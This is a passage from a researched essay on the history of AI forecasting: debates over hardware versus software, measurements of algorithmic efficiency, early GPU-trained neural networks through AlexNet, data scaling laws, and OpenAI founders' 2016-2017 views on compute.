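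They called the main difficulty the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, according to extracts in *Existential risk from AI*, an online set of notes. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their claim that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more", because a closer look reveals more variation among neurons. They added that major discoveries, such as neuroplasticity (the brain's ability to reorganise itself), come at irregular intervals.

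AI Impacts counters that slow progress towards a distant goal does not show that people will miss a particular date. To show that, Allen and Greaves would have needed some measure of the distance and the speed, but they offered only qualitative claims.

Allen and Greaves were right that neuroscience would not supply the software quickly, but this mattered much less than they expected. Their weakest premise was that advanced software requires a deep understanding of cognition first, since language models were developed without one.

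### How little the genome specifies

In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen and Greaves had cited only his 2001 essay and did not seem to have read his 2005 book. They had pointed out that his law of accelerating returns was not a law of physics, and he answered by comparing it to thermodynamics, in which nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule but the gas as a whole behaves predictably. The comparison is weak for software. A gas is predictable because it has an enormous number of molecules, none of which matters much, whereas a few inventions can account for most of the progress in a field.

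Allen and Greaves had suggested that every structure in the brain was unique. Kurzweil's better argument was that the genome is far too small to specify so many different structures. He estimated that the brain's design takes tens of millions of bytes, although the brain has about 100 trillion connections. He believed this was possible because the cortex repeats similar mechanisms for recognising patterns about a billion times.

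Kurzweil gave different estimates of how much useful information the genome holds after compression removes its repetition. *One Half an Argument*, his earlier reply to Lanier on the website Edge, gives 23 million bytes. *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* gives 30 to 100 million, and Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) quotes him as saying about 50 million. The differences hardly affect the argument. Fifty million bytes is 400 million bits, or one bit for every 250,000 connections in the brain. Even the uncompressed genome, at 800 million bytes, has only one bit for every 16,000 or so. Repetition, chance and learning must therefore determine nearly all the connections.

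This is a good answer to the claim that programmers would have to design an artificial mind circuit by circuit. Similarly, a fairly short program trains a large neural network, whose billions of weights come from data. But a design's length is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years and vast numbers of animals to find the brain's design.

According to Skepticblog, Kurzweil also agreed that nobody could work out the brain's design from the genome alone. He still planned to study the brain itself, so the complexity brake remained a problem for him. He said that much of AI had progressed "without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions", and he expected methods inspired by biology to speed up that progress.

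### Why vision researchers disagreed

Moravec had already replied in *ripples and puddles* that software might be the only obstacle to reasoning, but that sight and hearing involved too much raw data for the computers of the time. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he explained why many AI researchers had nevertheless thought their computers were powerful enough.

The first computers could do as much arithmetic as thousands of clerks, which made them look far more powerful than a person. Moravec thought this comparison misleading because people are so bad at arithmetic. A person has tens of billions of neurons but struggles to process about one digit a second. If someone could rewire a brain into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, it would do a trillion calculations a second, a million times as many as early computers. Vision researchers were less impressed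 by their machines because they waited hours for a serious analysis of one image.

The amount of raw data proves only that a slow computer cannot see in real time, as McCarthy's objection of 1976 implied. Moravec had a more useful point about the balance between computing power and insight, which he illustrated with different ways to imitate a brain:

| What the program imitates | Computing power needed | What people have to discover |
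|---|---|---|
| Each neuron | Very large | How neurons behave and how they are connected |
| Groups of a few hundred neurons, such as edge detectors | About 100 trillion calculations per second | An efficient algorithm for each group's job |
| Intelligence in a highly abstract way | Perhaps no more than computers had in 2000 | Programs that might take "lifetimes of work by world-class geniuses" |

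Moravec accepted that his opponents could be right in principle about existing computers, but he argued that more computing power would let people use less efficient programs, which are easier to find.

### Three versions of the objection

People who say that software is the obstacle may mean very different things. Each of these claims about computing power and ideas would leave different evidence:

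| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| No amount of computing power helps without new ideas | Old methods stop improving on faster machines, while new methods bring large gains even on slow ones |
| Computing power helps people find the ideas | Important methods come from experiments that earlier computers could not have run in a reasonable time |
| General learning methods replace most hand-written ideas | Simple learning methods keep improving with more compute and data, and overtake programs that rely on human knowledge |

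Allen and Greaves came closest to claiming that nothing helps without new ideas, while Moravec argued that computing power helps people find them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) supports Moravec's view, noting that more compute lets researchers run more experiments to test algorithms. It also cites AI researcher Rich Sutton's view that breakthroughs have more often come from simple algorithms that can use more compute than from hand-designed knowledge. These two points are compatible, since people still have to invent and test those algorithms.

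### Did software keep pace with chips?

Researchers can measure algorithmic progress by comparing how much computation old and new programs need for the same task. In 2013 Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, did this for several areas, including chess, Go, physics simulation and certain problems in logic. Hernandez and Brown report in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that she concluded better algorithms had typically contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware.

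Grace's estimates required much judgement. For chess and Go, she estimated how much a program's rating rises when the hardware doubles in speed, then attributed the rest of the improvement to software. She also warned that her figures were probably optimistic, because people notice and measure problems where progress is fast.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from mixed-integer programming, a method for problems such as scheduling, in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Robert Bixby ran successive versions of commercial software on 1,892 such problems, using the same hardware throughout. The software's speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years, a gain of roughly 700,000 times, compared with about 1,500 times from Moore's law. Bixby ran a company that sold this software, so he had an interest in showing progress. But he also stopped any run that reached 30,000 seconds, which understated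 how slow the older versions were.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes another direct comparison. In 2020, researchers ran logic programs from 2019 on computers from 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. The new programs on old computers solved about as many problems as the old programs on new computers. But progress varied greatly between fields. A 2021 survey of more than 100 families of algorithms found that between 30 and 43 per cent had outpaced hardware on problems of moderate size, while many others had stagnated. Lanier was therefore right that some software lagged behind hardware, but wrong to treat the lag as general.

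For neural networks, Hernandez and Brown, both at OpenAI, used AlexNet as their standard, a 2012 image-recognition network that started a wave of interest in neural networks. They trained later networks on the same images and recorded how much compute each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy, which was to have the right answer among its five best guesses 79.1 per cent of the time. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and used half as much compute on each pass. The compute required had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same seven years.

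The factor of 44 depends on some details of the experiment. AlexNet had reached 99.6 per cent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the images. If its developers had stopped there, the factor would have been 30. Hernandez and Brown also made the size of the corrections shrink more smoothly during training, which often raised the measured gain by a factor of two to four.

"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" argues that its measure of efficiency gains underestimates the value of new ideas, because it starts counting only after somebody has shown that a task is possible. Scaling up an earlier game-playing program until it matched AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional at Go, might easily have taken a thousand times as much compute. Still, the compute used in the largest AI experiments grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, while measured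 efficiency grew only 25-fold.

Ho and colleagues studied language models from 2012 to 2023, using published results and some tests of their own. They had complete data for about 231 models. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and it normally falls as the number of weights, N, and the amount of training text, D, increase. Ho and colleagues assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as more weights and more text:

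loss = A / N′^α + B / D′^β, where N′ = N exp(aT) and D′ = D exp(bT).

T is the number of years since a chosen starting date, and the other letters are constants that Ho and colleagues estimated from the data. They found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved roughly every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. This is much faster than Moore's law. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast of AI also started from the brain's computing power, had assumed slower algorithmic progress. Even so, Ho and colleagues found that growth in compute had contributed more to better performance than algorithms had.

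The formula assumes that an improvement multiplies the value of compute by the same factor for small and large models. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which newer models gain more from scale, and these fitted the data almost as well. They therefore could not tell from their data whether improvements help everybody equally or mainly those with the biggest computers.

### Gains that appear mainly at scale

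Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without particular improvements and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute on their own. The separate gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the older design.

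The older design, the LSTM, reads text one word at a time and carries a summary forward. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, can relate all the words in a passage to one another directly. As Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs to lower losses, the transformer's advantage grew from a factor of 7.9 to 29. Extending the curves to the compute used in 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

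They extended the curves further, to a typical large training run of 2023 with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and estimated the total gain since 2012 from these factors:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Does it grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer instead of LSTM | 352 | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7 | Yes |
| All the other improvements they counted | 2.6 | No |
| Total | About 3,360 | Mostly |

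Measured logarithmically, the two improvements that depend on scale account for 88 per cent of the total gain. For a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only a factor of about 20, which is less than the gain from a decade of Moore's law.

These figures rest on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million weights, and a small error in the slope of the LSTM curve would change the factor of 352 considerably. Researchers have also spent much less effort tuning LSTMs for large scale. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 implied by Ho and colleagues' estimates. Better training data, which the experiments did not test, may explain part of the difference.

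If the result holds, it counts against both simple positions. The transformer was a new idea, and the same computers would have achieved much less without it. But a researcher without much compute would have seen only a modest improvement from it. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might even perform worse than their rivals in small tests and better only at large scale.

The result also means that algorithmic progress has no single rate. Gundlach and colleagues imagined a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture of experts, a refinement that activates only part of the network for each word. Their efficiency would appear to grow by about 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but they would always be twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. Measured progress in algorithms can therefore be partly due to growth in compute.

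### What it cost to find the methods

Moravec's claim that computing power helps people find ideas needs separate evidence, because someone with a small computer could still invent a method that works best on large ones. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates how much compute the inventors of each improvement used in their published experiments.

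Excluding improvements that needed hardly any calculation, total compute rose about 2.5-fold a year. The computing power a dollar buys rose only 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were spending more as well as benefiting from cheaper chips. But about half of the improvements needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train its 2019 language model, GPT-2. A quarter needed negligible total compute, though some of these required many chips at once. For example, ZeRO divides training among many processors, and its inventors tested it on hardware capable of 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

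Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so they understate the compute used. But people tend to use whatever computers they have, and researchers with less compute might have found less demanding ways to test the same ideas. Rising use is therefore weaker evidence for Moravec's claim than it seems.

Comparison with older hardware favours Moravec more. The experiments for the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight graphics chips, a small amount by recent standards. According to Moravec, an AI researcher in 1998 had a computer of about 500 MIPS. If one instruction counts as one operation, that computer would have needed about 2,500 years to run the same experiments. Even a hundredth of the computation would have taken 25 years. The Virginia Tech cluster of 2004 could have done the full amount in under seven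 weeks at top speed, but it cost about six million dollars.

Allen and Greaves were right that computing power would not be enough without new methods. They were wrong to expect those methods to depend on a deep understanding of the mind, since many came from experiments that few researchers could have afforded in 2000. Moravec better explained how computing power and new methods are connected, although he expected the experiments to involve robots.

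## 2004 to 2012: graphics chips and the first large networks

Neural network researchers began experimenting with graphics chips around 2004, and by 2012 these chips could train networks with tens of millions of weights in a few days. Most of the evidence below comes from papers the teams wrote at the time. These papers show which teams believed larger networks would be more capable and which only wanted their programs to run faster.

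### Why graphics chips suit neural networks

Programmers store the weights of a layer in a table with one row for each unit, and the inputs in a second table with one column for each training example. For unit i and example j, the computer calculates

m_ij = w_i1 x_1j + w_i2 x_2j + … + w_iN x_Nj + b_i,

where b_i is a constant that the network learns for that unit. It then applies the unit's function to the result. This is matrix multiplication with one extra addition. A layer with 1,000 units and 1,000 inputs needs 100,000 such sums to process 100 examples. No sum depends on another, so a chip can work on many of them at once. Backpropagation adds two more matrix multiplications, one to carry the errors back to the layer below and one to calculate the corrections to the weights.

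Manufacturers designed graphics chips to draw game scenes by running the same short program for every pixel. Steinkraus, Buck and Simard explained in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005) that each run can change only its own pixel, so the chip can process pixels in any order and many at a time. The chip can multiply matrices this way if each pixel stores one entry of the product.

Networks for images are usually convolutional, meaning that each unit takes input from a small patch of the image and units at different positions share the same weights. Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, turned this calculation into a matrix multiplication too. Their program copies each patch into its own column, so a patch of 5 by 5 pixels becomes a column of 25 numbers. This takes more memory, because overlapping patches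 repeat many pixels, but the program can then compute the whole layer with one multiplication. Caffe, a widely used neural network program, later used the same method. Warden (2015), in *Why GEMM is at the heart of deep learning*, reports that in a network with AlexNet's design, the layers that rely on matrix multiplication take 95 per cent of the time on a graphics chip.

### Small gains on small networks

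Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, used an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro card to find text in images. Their network took a window of 11 by 11 pixels as input and had 30 units in each hidden layer, so it probably had fewer than 5,000 weights. The card ran it about 20 times as fast as an ordinary processor, although preparing the data took 88 per cent of the card's time. Oh and Jung sped up running the finished network but not training it. They wanted to detect text in real time without paying for special hardware, and made no claim about larger networks.

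Steinkraus and his colleagues used a graphics card to train a network with up to 1,000 hidden units to read the handwritten digits of MNIST. An Nvidia GeForce 6800 Ultra trained it 3.3 times as fast as their basic program on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. But Intel's mathematical software made the Pentium 2.2 times as fast, so the card was only about 50 per cent faster than the Pentium running that software. An ATI card was seven times as fast as the basic program, but its arithmetic was less precise and the trained network made about twice as many errors. A graphics card sped up the convolutional networks of Chellapilla and colleagues by a factor of 3.1 to 4.1, compared with 2.4 to 3.0 for better software on an ordinary processor.

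These Microsoft researchers used graphics cards because training a handwriting recogniser took one to three weeks for each language. One of the three 2005 authors had also seen several attempts to build special hardware for machine learning fail because it was expensive, unreliable and soon obsolete. In 1989 DARPA's panels had expected such special chips to advance the field. Graphics cards, by contrast, cost $200 to $500 because gamers bought them in large numbers, and new models could still run old programs.

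Steinkraus and colleagues predicted that the speed-up would increase with each generation of cards, because graphics chips were improving faster than ordinary processors. They were right. Within five years, other researchers reported speed-ups of 40 to 70 times, though on larger networks. Steinkraus and colleagues also considered support vector machines and several other methods, but rejected them because those methods fetched too much data from memory. Cheap graphics chips therefore helped neural networks more than some of their rivals, at least until programmers adapted the rival methods to the chips as well.

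### A case for scale, without a test of accuracy

Raina, Madhavan and Ng, at Stanford, were the first of these teams to argue clearly for larger networks. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009), they listed recent deep belief networks with 1.6 to 3.8 million parameters and set out to train one with 100 million. They thought that larger networks or more training data "might produce very significant performance benefits", by analogy with the gains that Banko and Brill and Google's translation group had got from more text.

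They compared an Nvidia GTX 280 card with a dual-core processor on single layers of different sizes, using small patches of natural images as data. The table gives the time to process a million examples.

| Weights | Processor | Graphics card | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 13 |
| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16 |
| 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68 |
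| 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 73 |

The graphics card's speed advantage over an ordinary processor was much larger on the network with 37 million weights than on the one with 4.2 million, mainly because the processor took more than three times as long per weight there. The card's time per weight hardly changed.

The card was 70 times as fast on a layer with 45 million weights. The largest network had 96 million weights in four layers, and its units were connected only to small patches of the image. On models of that type the card was about ten times as fast, which cut the training time from several weeks to around a day. People sometimes combine the two results and wrongly say that the card was 70 times as fast on a network of 100 million parameters.

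The paper by Raina and colleagues is good evidence that they believed in scale in 2009, but it did not test whether they were right, because it reported no accuracy figures for their large networks.

### An old method on new hardware

A Swiss group ran such a test the next year. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* why nobody had trained very large plain networks on MNIST. Researchers had blamed the failure of many-layered networks on the fading error signal, but the group wondered whether these networks just needed more training time.

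The researchers trained the network with ordinary backpropagation, small random starting weights and an old type of unit. They used no convolution and no earlier training on unlabelled data. Before each pass through the 60,000 training images, the program rotated, stretched and distorted them slightly, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. A GTX 280 graphics card ran the training calculations 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor.

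| Hidden layers | Weights | Errors on 10,000 test digits | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 million | 49 | 23 hours |
| 3 | 3.3 million | 46 | 44 hours |
| 4 | 6.7 million | 41 | 67 hours |
| 5 | 12.1 million | 35 | 115 hours |
| 9 | 8.9 million | 44 | 108 hours |

The best network had an error rate of 0.35 per cent. The previous record was 0.39 per cent, a difference of only four errors, which could easily be chance. More importantly, a plain method had matched much more complicated ones. Training the best network would have taken about six months without the graphics card. It took more than 10¹⁵ weight updates of about six operations each, or roughly 10¹⁶ FLOP in total. That was at least 100,000 times as much as LeCun's group had used in 1989.

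Cireşan's group succeeded with five hidden layers despite keeping the old type of unit and simple random initial weights, the two faults of method in Hinton's list of what went wrong in the 1980s. They did it by using more computation and more varied data. But recognizing digits is an easy problem, and their network with nine hidden layers did worse than a smaller one with four.

Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", though they expected methods that combined the two to prevail. This was a general belief about scale, with no date or target. The group soon lowered the error to 0.31 per cent by combining several networks, in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011). A year before AlexNet, *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*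 reported the best published results on three image benchmarks, using convolutional networks on graphics cards.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a senior member of the group, had been writing about hardware for years, but he had not always expected it to favour feedforward networks like the digit networks of 2010. In *The New AI* (2003), he argued that advances in hardware meant the time had come to search the space of all algorithms, which he contrasted with the "limited space" of ordinary feedforward networks.

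In a 2006 talk, published as *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), Schmidhuber attributed much of the practical progress since 1990 to hardware, which had become about 1,000 times faster per euro each decade. He saw few if any fundamental breakthroughs in algorithms over that period. Like Moravec, he also blamed part of AI's bad reputation on earlier forecasters who expected machines with a tiny fraction of the brain's computing power to reach human level. Yet he thought the most important recent development was mathematical theory, such as proofs that certain learning methods are optimal. He was early to stress computing power, but before 2010 he did not place his main hopes for general intelligence in it.

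### A billion connections

Andrew Ng, who had co-written the 2009 Stanford paper, then worked with Google on a much larger network. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues suspected that networks had learned only simple features, such as edges, partly because researchers kept shrinking their models and datasets to save time. They therefore increased the size of the network, the amount of data and the computing power together. Their network had a billion connections and learned from 10 million unlabelled frames of YouTube videos. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores and used no graphics cards.

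The network learned to compress each image and reconstruct it. Afterwards, one of its units responded mainly to faces, although the training images had no labels. Used alone as a face detector, this unit was right 81.7 per cent of the time, compared with 64.8 per cent for always answering "no face". Other units responded to cats and human bodies. The team then trained the network on labelled images in about 22,000 categories, and it classified 15.8 per cent of new images correctly, compared with a previous best of 9.3 per cent.

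The design of the network mattered even at this scale. The team gave two other learning methods, deep autoencoders and a clustering method, the same 1,000 machines for three days, and their best face detectors reached only about 72 per cent. These experiments do not support the claim in Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google* that the advance came from "just throwing more computation at the problem". The same network reached 13.6 per cent when it learned from labelled images alone, so unlabelled data also contributed less to the record than the publicity about cats might suggest.

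Le and colleagues clearly thought scale mattered. They called their network tiny compared with the human visual cortex, which has a million times as many neurons and synapses, but they did not estimate when a network would reach that size.

In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013), Coates, Huval and colleagues set out to make such experiments affordable. They trained a similar network with 1.8 billion parameters in a couple of days on three machines, each with four graphics cards. They then used 16 machines to train a network with 11.2 billion parameters on the same 10 million images.

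| Best single unit as a detector of | Guessing | 1.8 billion parameters | 11.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 64.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
| Upper bodies | 64.7% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| Cats | 64.7% | 73.0% | 69.4% |

The larger network did worse on all three tests, which surprised Coates and colleagues. They thought that networks of this size might need new algorithms. They had also increased the parameters sixfold without adding data, and the tests, which measured only the best single unit, could miss knowledge spread over many units. Even so, the result counts against the simplest form of the scaling hypothesis, that a larger network is always better.

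### ImageNet and AlexNet

Le's team took its labelled images from ImageNet, a project led by the computer vision researcher Fei-Fei Li. Most of her colleagues were trying to improve algorithms on datasets with a few dozen or a few hundred categories. In 2009 her team announced that they would collect 500 to 1,000 images for most of the 80,000 categories of nouns in WordNet, an electronic dictionary. They found candidate images with search engines and paid people online to check them. By 2011 ImageNet had about 14 million images in 22,000 categories.

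Li later recalled that colleagues had advised her against the project. She may have remembered this as more dramatic than it was, but the 2009 plan shows how large her bet on data was. She did not predict that neural networks in particular would benefit. The winners of the first two annual ImageNet competitions, in 2010 and 2011, used hand-designed features and support vector machines, so a large dataset alone was not enough to bring about the shift to neural networks.

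In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won the ImageNet contest with a convolutional network now known as AlexNet. Entries had to name the main object in a photograph from 1,000 categories. The correct answer was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the test images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The winning entry averaged the predictions of several networks, some of which had also been trained on the rest of ImageNet, but a single network had an error rate of only about 18 per cent.

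AlexNet had 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million images. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, which were made for gamers. Processing one image takes about 0.7 billion multiplications and as many additions, so the training compute was roughly

90 passes × 1.2 million images × 0.7 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

An AI researcher's computer in 1998 would have needed nearly thirty years to train AlexNet. By 2012, almost any laboratory could afford the two graphics cards used to train it. This supports Moravec's argument about the machines that ordinary researchers can afford.

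*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) stated that its results could be improved "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". It based this on experiments in which larger networks and longer training had helped, and added that its networks were still many orders of magnitude short of the human visual system. The paper is early written evidence that Ilya Sutskever, a co-author who later became a leading advocate of scale, believed more computing power and data would bring better results. The forecast covers only image recognition and gives no rate of progress.

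The error rate in the same competition fell below 4 per cent by 2015, when the winning team used networks such as ResNet-152. Training that network took about twenty times as much compute as training AlexNet, so faster chips helped, as predicted. But the team used the same 1.2 million images, and it needed a new design because adding layers had begun to make networks worse.

### Did new components make the difference?

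A rival explanation of AlexNet's success is that it relied on better components, especially dropout and rectified units, which turn negative values into zero. The strongest evidence for this is a test by Hinton's own group. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) trained an earlier convolutional network on ImageNet with and without dropout. Its first guess was wrong 48.6 per cent of the time without dropout and 42.4 per cent with it. The best earlier method had an error of 45.7 per cent, so the network set a record only with dropout.

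The comparison slightly favours dropout, because the group chose the network design that worked best with dropout. A different design might have done better without it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the previous record was an error rate of 18.5 per cent. Hinton and colleagues reached 16.6 per cent without dropout and 15.6 per cent with it.

Dropout also depends on computing power. It prevents a network with many weights from memorising its training examples, so it is most useful to people who can train such networks. In AlexNet, it roughly doubled the number of training steps. The group tried many designs before choosing one, which would have been impractical if each trial had taken months.

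Rectified units mainly saved time, though by a rough calculation they saved much less than the graphics cards did. In a test on CIFAR-10, Krizhevsky and his colleagues found that a small network with these units reached a given training error six times as fast as one with an older type. If the same factor applied to AlexNet, training it with the older units would have taken about a month instead of less than a week. Training it on one ordinary processor instead of two graphics cards would have taken more than a year, assuming the 40-fold difference that Cireşan's group measured.

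Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016), in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, tested many such choices separately and then together, including the type of unit, the width of the network, and the cleanliness of the data. The combined improvement was only slightly smaller than the sum of the separate improvements, so the components worked largely independently and no single one accounted for the gain. They used smaller images, which made the tests about ten times as fast but meant they would have missed any component that helps only at full scale.

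A comparison between AlexNet and Google's network suggests a larger role for method. On an ImageNet collection with about 10,000 categories, Le's team named 19.2 per cent of the images correctly. Krizhevsky and his colleagues reached 32.6 per cent with a version of AlexNet, although the two teams may have divided the images differently. Counting each card as 40 ordinary processors, their two cards were equivalent to about 80 processors, while Google used 1,000 machines. Their network also had far fewer weights. AlexNet made much better use of less computing power because it shared weights across the image and learned from labels.

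Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold reduction by 2019 in the compute needed to match AlexNet, which brings it down to about 10¹⁶ FLOP. Cireşan's group had used roughly that much on handwritten digits in 2010, running one graphics card for less than five days. The hardware of 2010 could therefore probably have trained a network as good as AlexNet if anyone had known the methods of 2019. Researchers found those methods through years of experiments on faster chips.

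## 2012 to 2019: researchers who bet on scale before GPT-2

After AlexNet, a few researchers argued that large networks with enough data would succeed at much more than naming objects in photographs. Many more agreed after OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. Gwern wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that by late 2020 researchers were rushing to explain how they had predicted it all along. The best evidence is therefore what people wrote or said before February 2019, including papers, a 2015 interview with Sutskever, and emails among OpenAI's founders that were made public through a lawsuit. The main exception is a note by Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of the AI company Anthropic, which he described from memory years later.

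### Slow neurons and ten layers

While presenting a translation system at a conference in December 2014, Sutskever said that anyone who trained a very big network on a very big dataset was sure to succeed. *Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2014), the paper behind the talk, reports a BLEU score of 34.81 for English to French, compared with 33.30 for an older statistical system. The new system used five LSTMs with 384 million parameters each, about thirty times AlexNet's total. At the rate Dean gave for Arabic, the older method would have needed about eight times as much text to gain 1.5 points.

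Sutskever based his confidence on an argument about the brain. A neuron fires about ten times in a tenth of a second, which is roughly how long people take to recognise an object. The brain must therefore recognise it in about ten successive steps, with many neurons working at once. A ten-layer network also takes ten steps, so some setting of its weights should do the same. Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions* reports on talks that Sutskever and Dean gave while both worked at Google. Both were confident that, given enough training data, large ten-layer networks could match people at any perception task that takes a person a tenth of a second.

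The argument makes it plausible that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Sutskever thought finding them required only data and training. He told Beyer (2015), in the interview *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, that if you train a very large, deep network on a lot of data, "you will almost necessarily succeed". He was largely right about vision and speech. But the argument covers only what people do in a fraction of a second, so it gives no reason to expect a network to plan or prove theorems.

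In the same interview, Sutskever called learning from unlabelled data mysterious and said it had not yet made a profound difference in any important application. GPT-2 later learned almost entirely from unlabelled text. Sutskever was right to bet on size in 2015, but he did not yet know which kind of training would benefit most from it.

### Speech recognition at Baidu

Andrew Ng joined the Chinese search company Baidu in 2014, and his group built a speech recogniser called Deep Speech. Older recognisers passed the sound through several stages that engineers had designed separately. Deep Speech used one network to turn sound into letters, and the group relied on more data and faster training to replace the engineers' expertise. *Deep Speech 2* (2015), the group's second paper, had Amodei as first author and used about 12,000 hours of English speech. The group also trained the network on smaller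 samples and found that each tenfold increase in data cut the error rate by about 40 per cent.

Amodei described this work in a 2023 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. He recalled adding layers, training for longer and adding data, and seeing "very consistent patterns". He thought he was lucky to have been assigned simply to build the best speech recogniser he could with plenty of data and graphics chips, because a young academic would have had to invent something clever. The 2015 paper supports his memory of the patterns in speech. He said that between 2014 and 2017, after seeing the patterns in games and robotics, he came to believe they held more generally, but the only evidence for that is his recollection.

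### How much data halves the error

In 2017 two groups measured the value of more data on a larger scale. Chen Sun and colleagues, mostly at Google, used 300 million images labeled by software, which got about a fifth of the labels wrong. They trained networks on samples of different sizes, then tested how well each network could be adapted to tasks such as finding objects in a scene. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, as Banko and Brill had found for words of text, and it was still rising at 300 million. Larger networks benefited more. But training first on the 300 million images raised accuracy on ImageNet by less than two percentage points.

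Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu studied translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each amount of data, they looked for the network size that gave the lowest error. Over a wide range, the error followed a power law:

error = a × D^(−b),

where D is the amount of training data, a is a constant and b is the exponent. They found exponents between about 0.07 and 0.35. To halve the error, the data has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/b):

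| Exponent b | Increase in data that halves the error |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | 7 times |
| 0.30 | 10 times |
| 0.22 (the rate in *Deep Speech 2*) | 23 times |
| 0.15 | 100 times |
| 0.07 | 20,000 times |

Language modelling had the lowest exponents of the four fields, so it looked the least promising. But a small fall in a language model's error can reflect an important ability. Gwern's example is a sentence in which Janelle ate some ice cream because "he" or "she" likes sweet things. Always choosing the right pronoun, rather than guessing, lowers a model's average error by less than 0.02 bits per character. Researchers could therefore use the 2017 curves to predict a model's error, but not when it would learn to reason or write a program.

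Hestness and colleagues also found in 2017 that better network designs lowered the error without making the curve steeper. Gundlach and colleagues later found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The results do not directly conflict, because Gundlach's team measured compute rather than data, but the 2017 finding may not apply to the transformer, the design that mattered most.

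Neither group predicted human-level AI. Their measurements supported the narrower claim that existing methods would keep improving with more data.

### What OpenAI's founders expected compute to buy

Sutskever, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015. Musk left in 2018 and later sued. OpenAI (2024) published some of the founders' emails in its defence, and *OpenAI Email Archives* collects these with others from the court files. The parties chose which emails to release and redacted some passages, but the emails are better evidence than later interviews because the writers did not know whether the bet would succeed.

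In February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because "we lack key ideas". He said computers might also be too slow, but he could not tell. He thought large clusters of computers were worth having but less important than talented people.

By June 2017 he attributed 95 per cent of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. University laboratories had previously been able to compete with Google because a large cluster only let a company run many experiments at once, which he considered a small advantage. New methods of combining hundreds of chips now let researchers run a single experiment a hundred times as large in about the same time, so a laboratory needed 10 to 100 times as much hardware as before to compete.

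He made the argument most fully in an email of 12 July 2017. He wrote that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train. If an experiment takes longer, researchers lose track of what they are testing, and if it takes less time, they use a bigger model. Computer speed therefore limits what they can discover. He compared AI to physics, where no amount of cleverness can make up for a particle accelerator that is too small. He thought several key ideas were still missing, including how to make a system curious and how to apply what it learns in one subject to another, but he expected researchers to find them once they had enough hardware.

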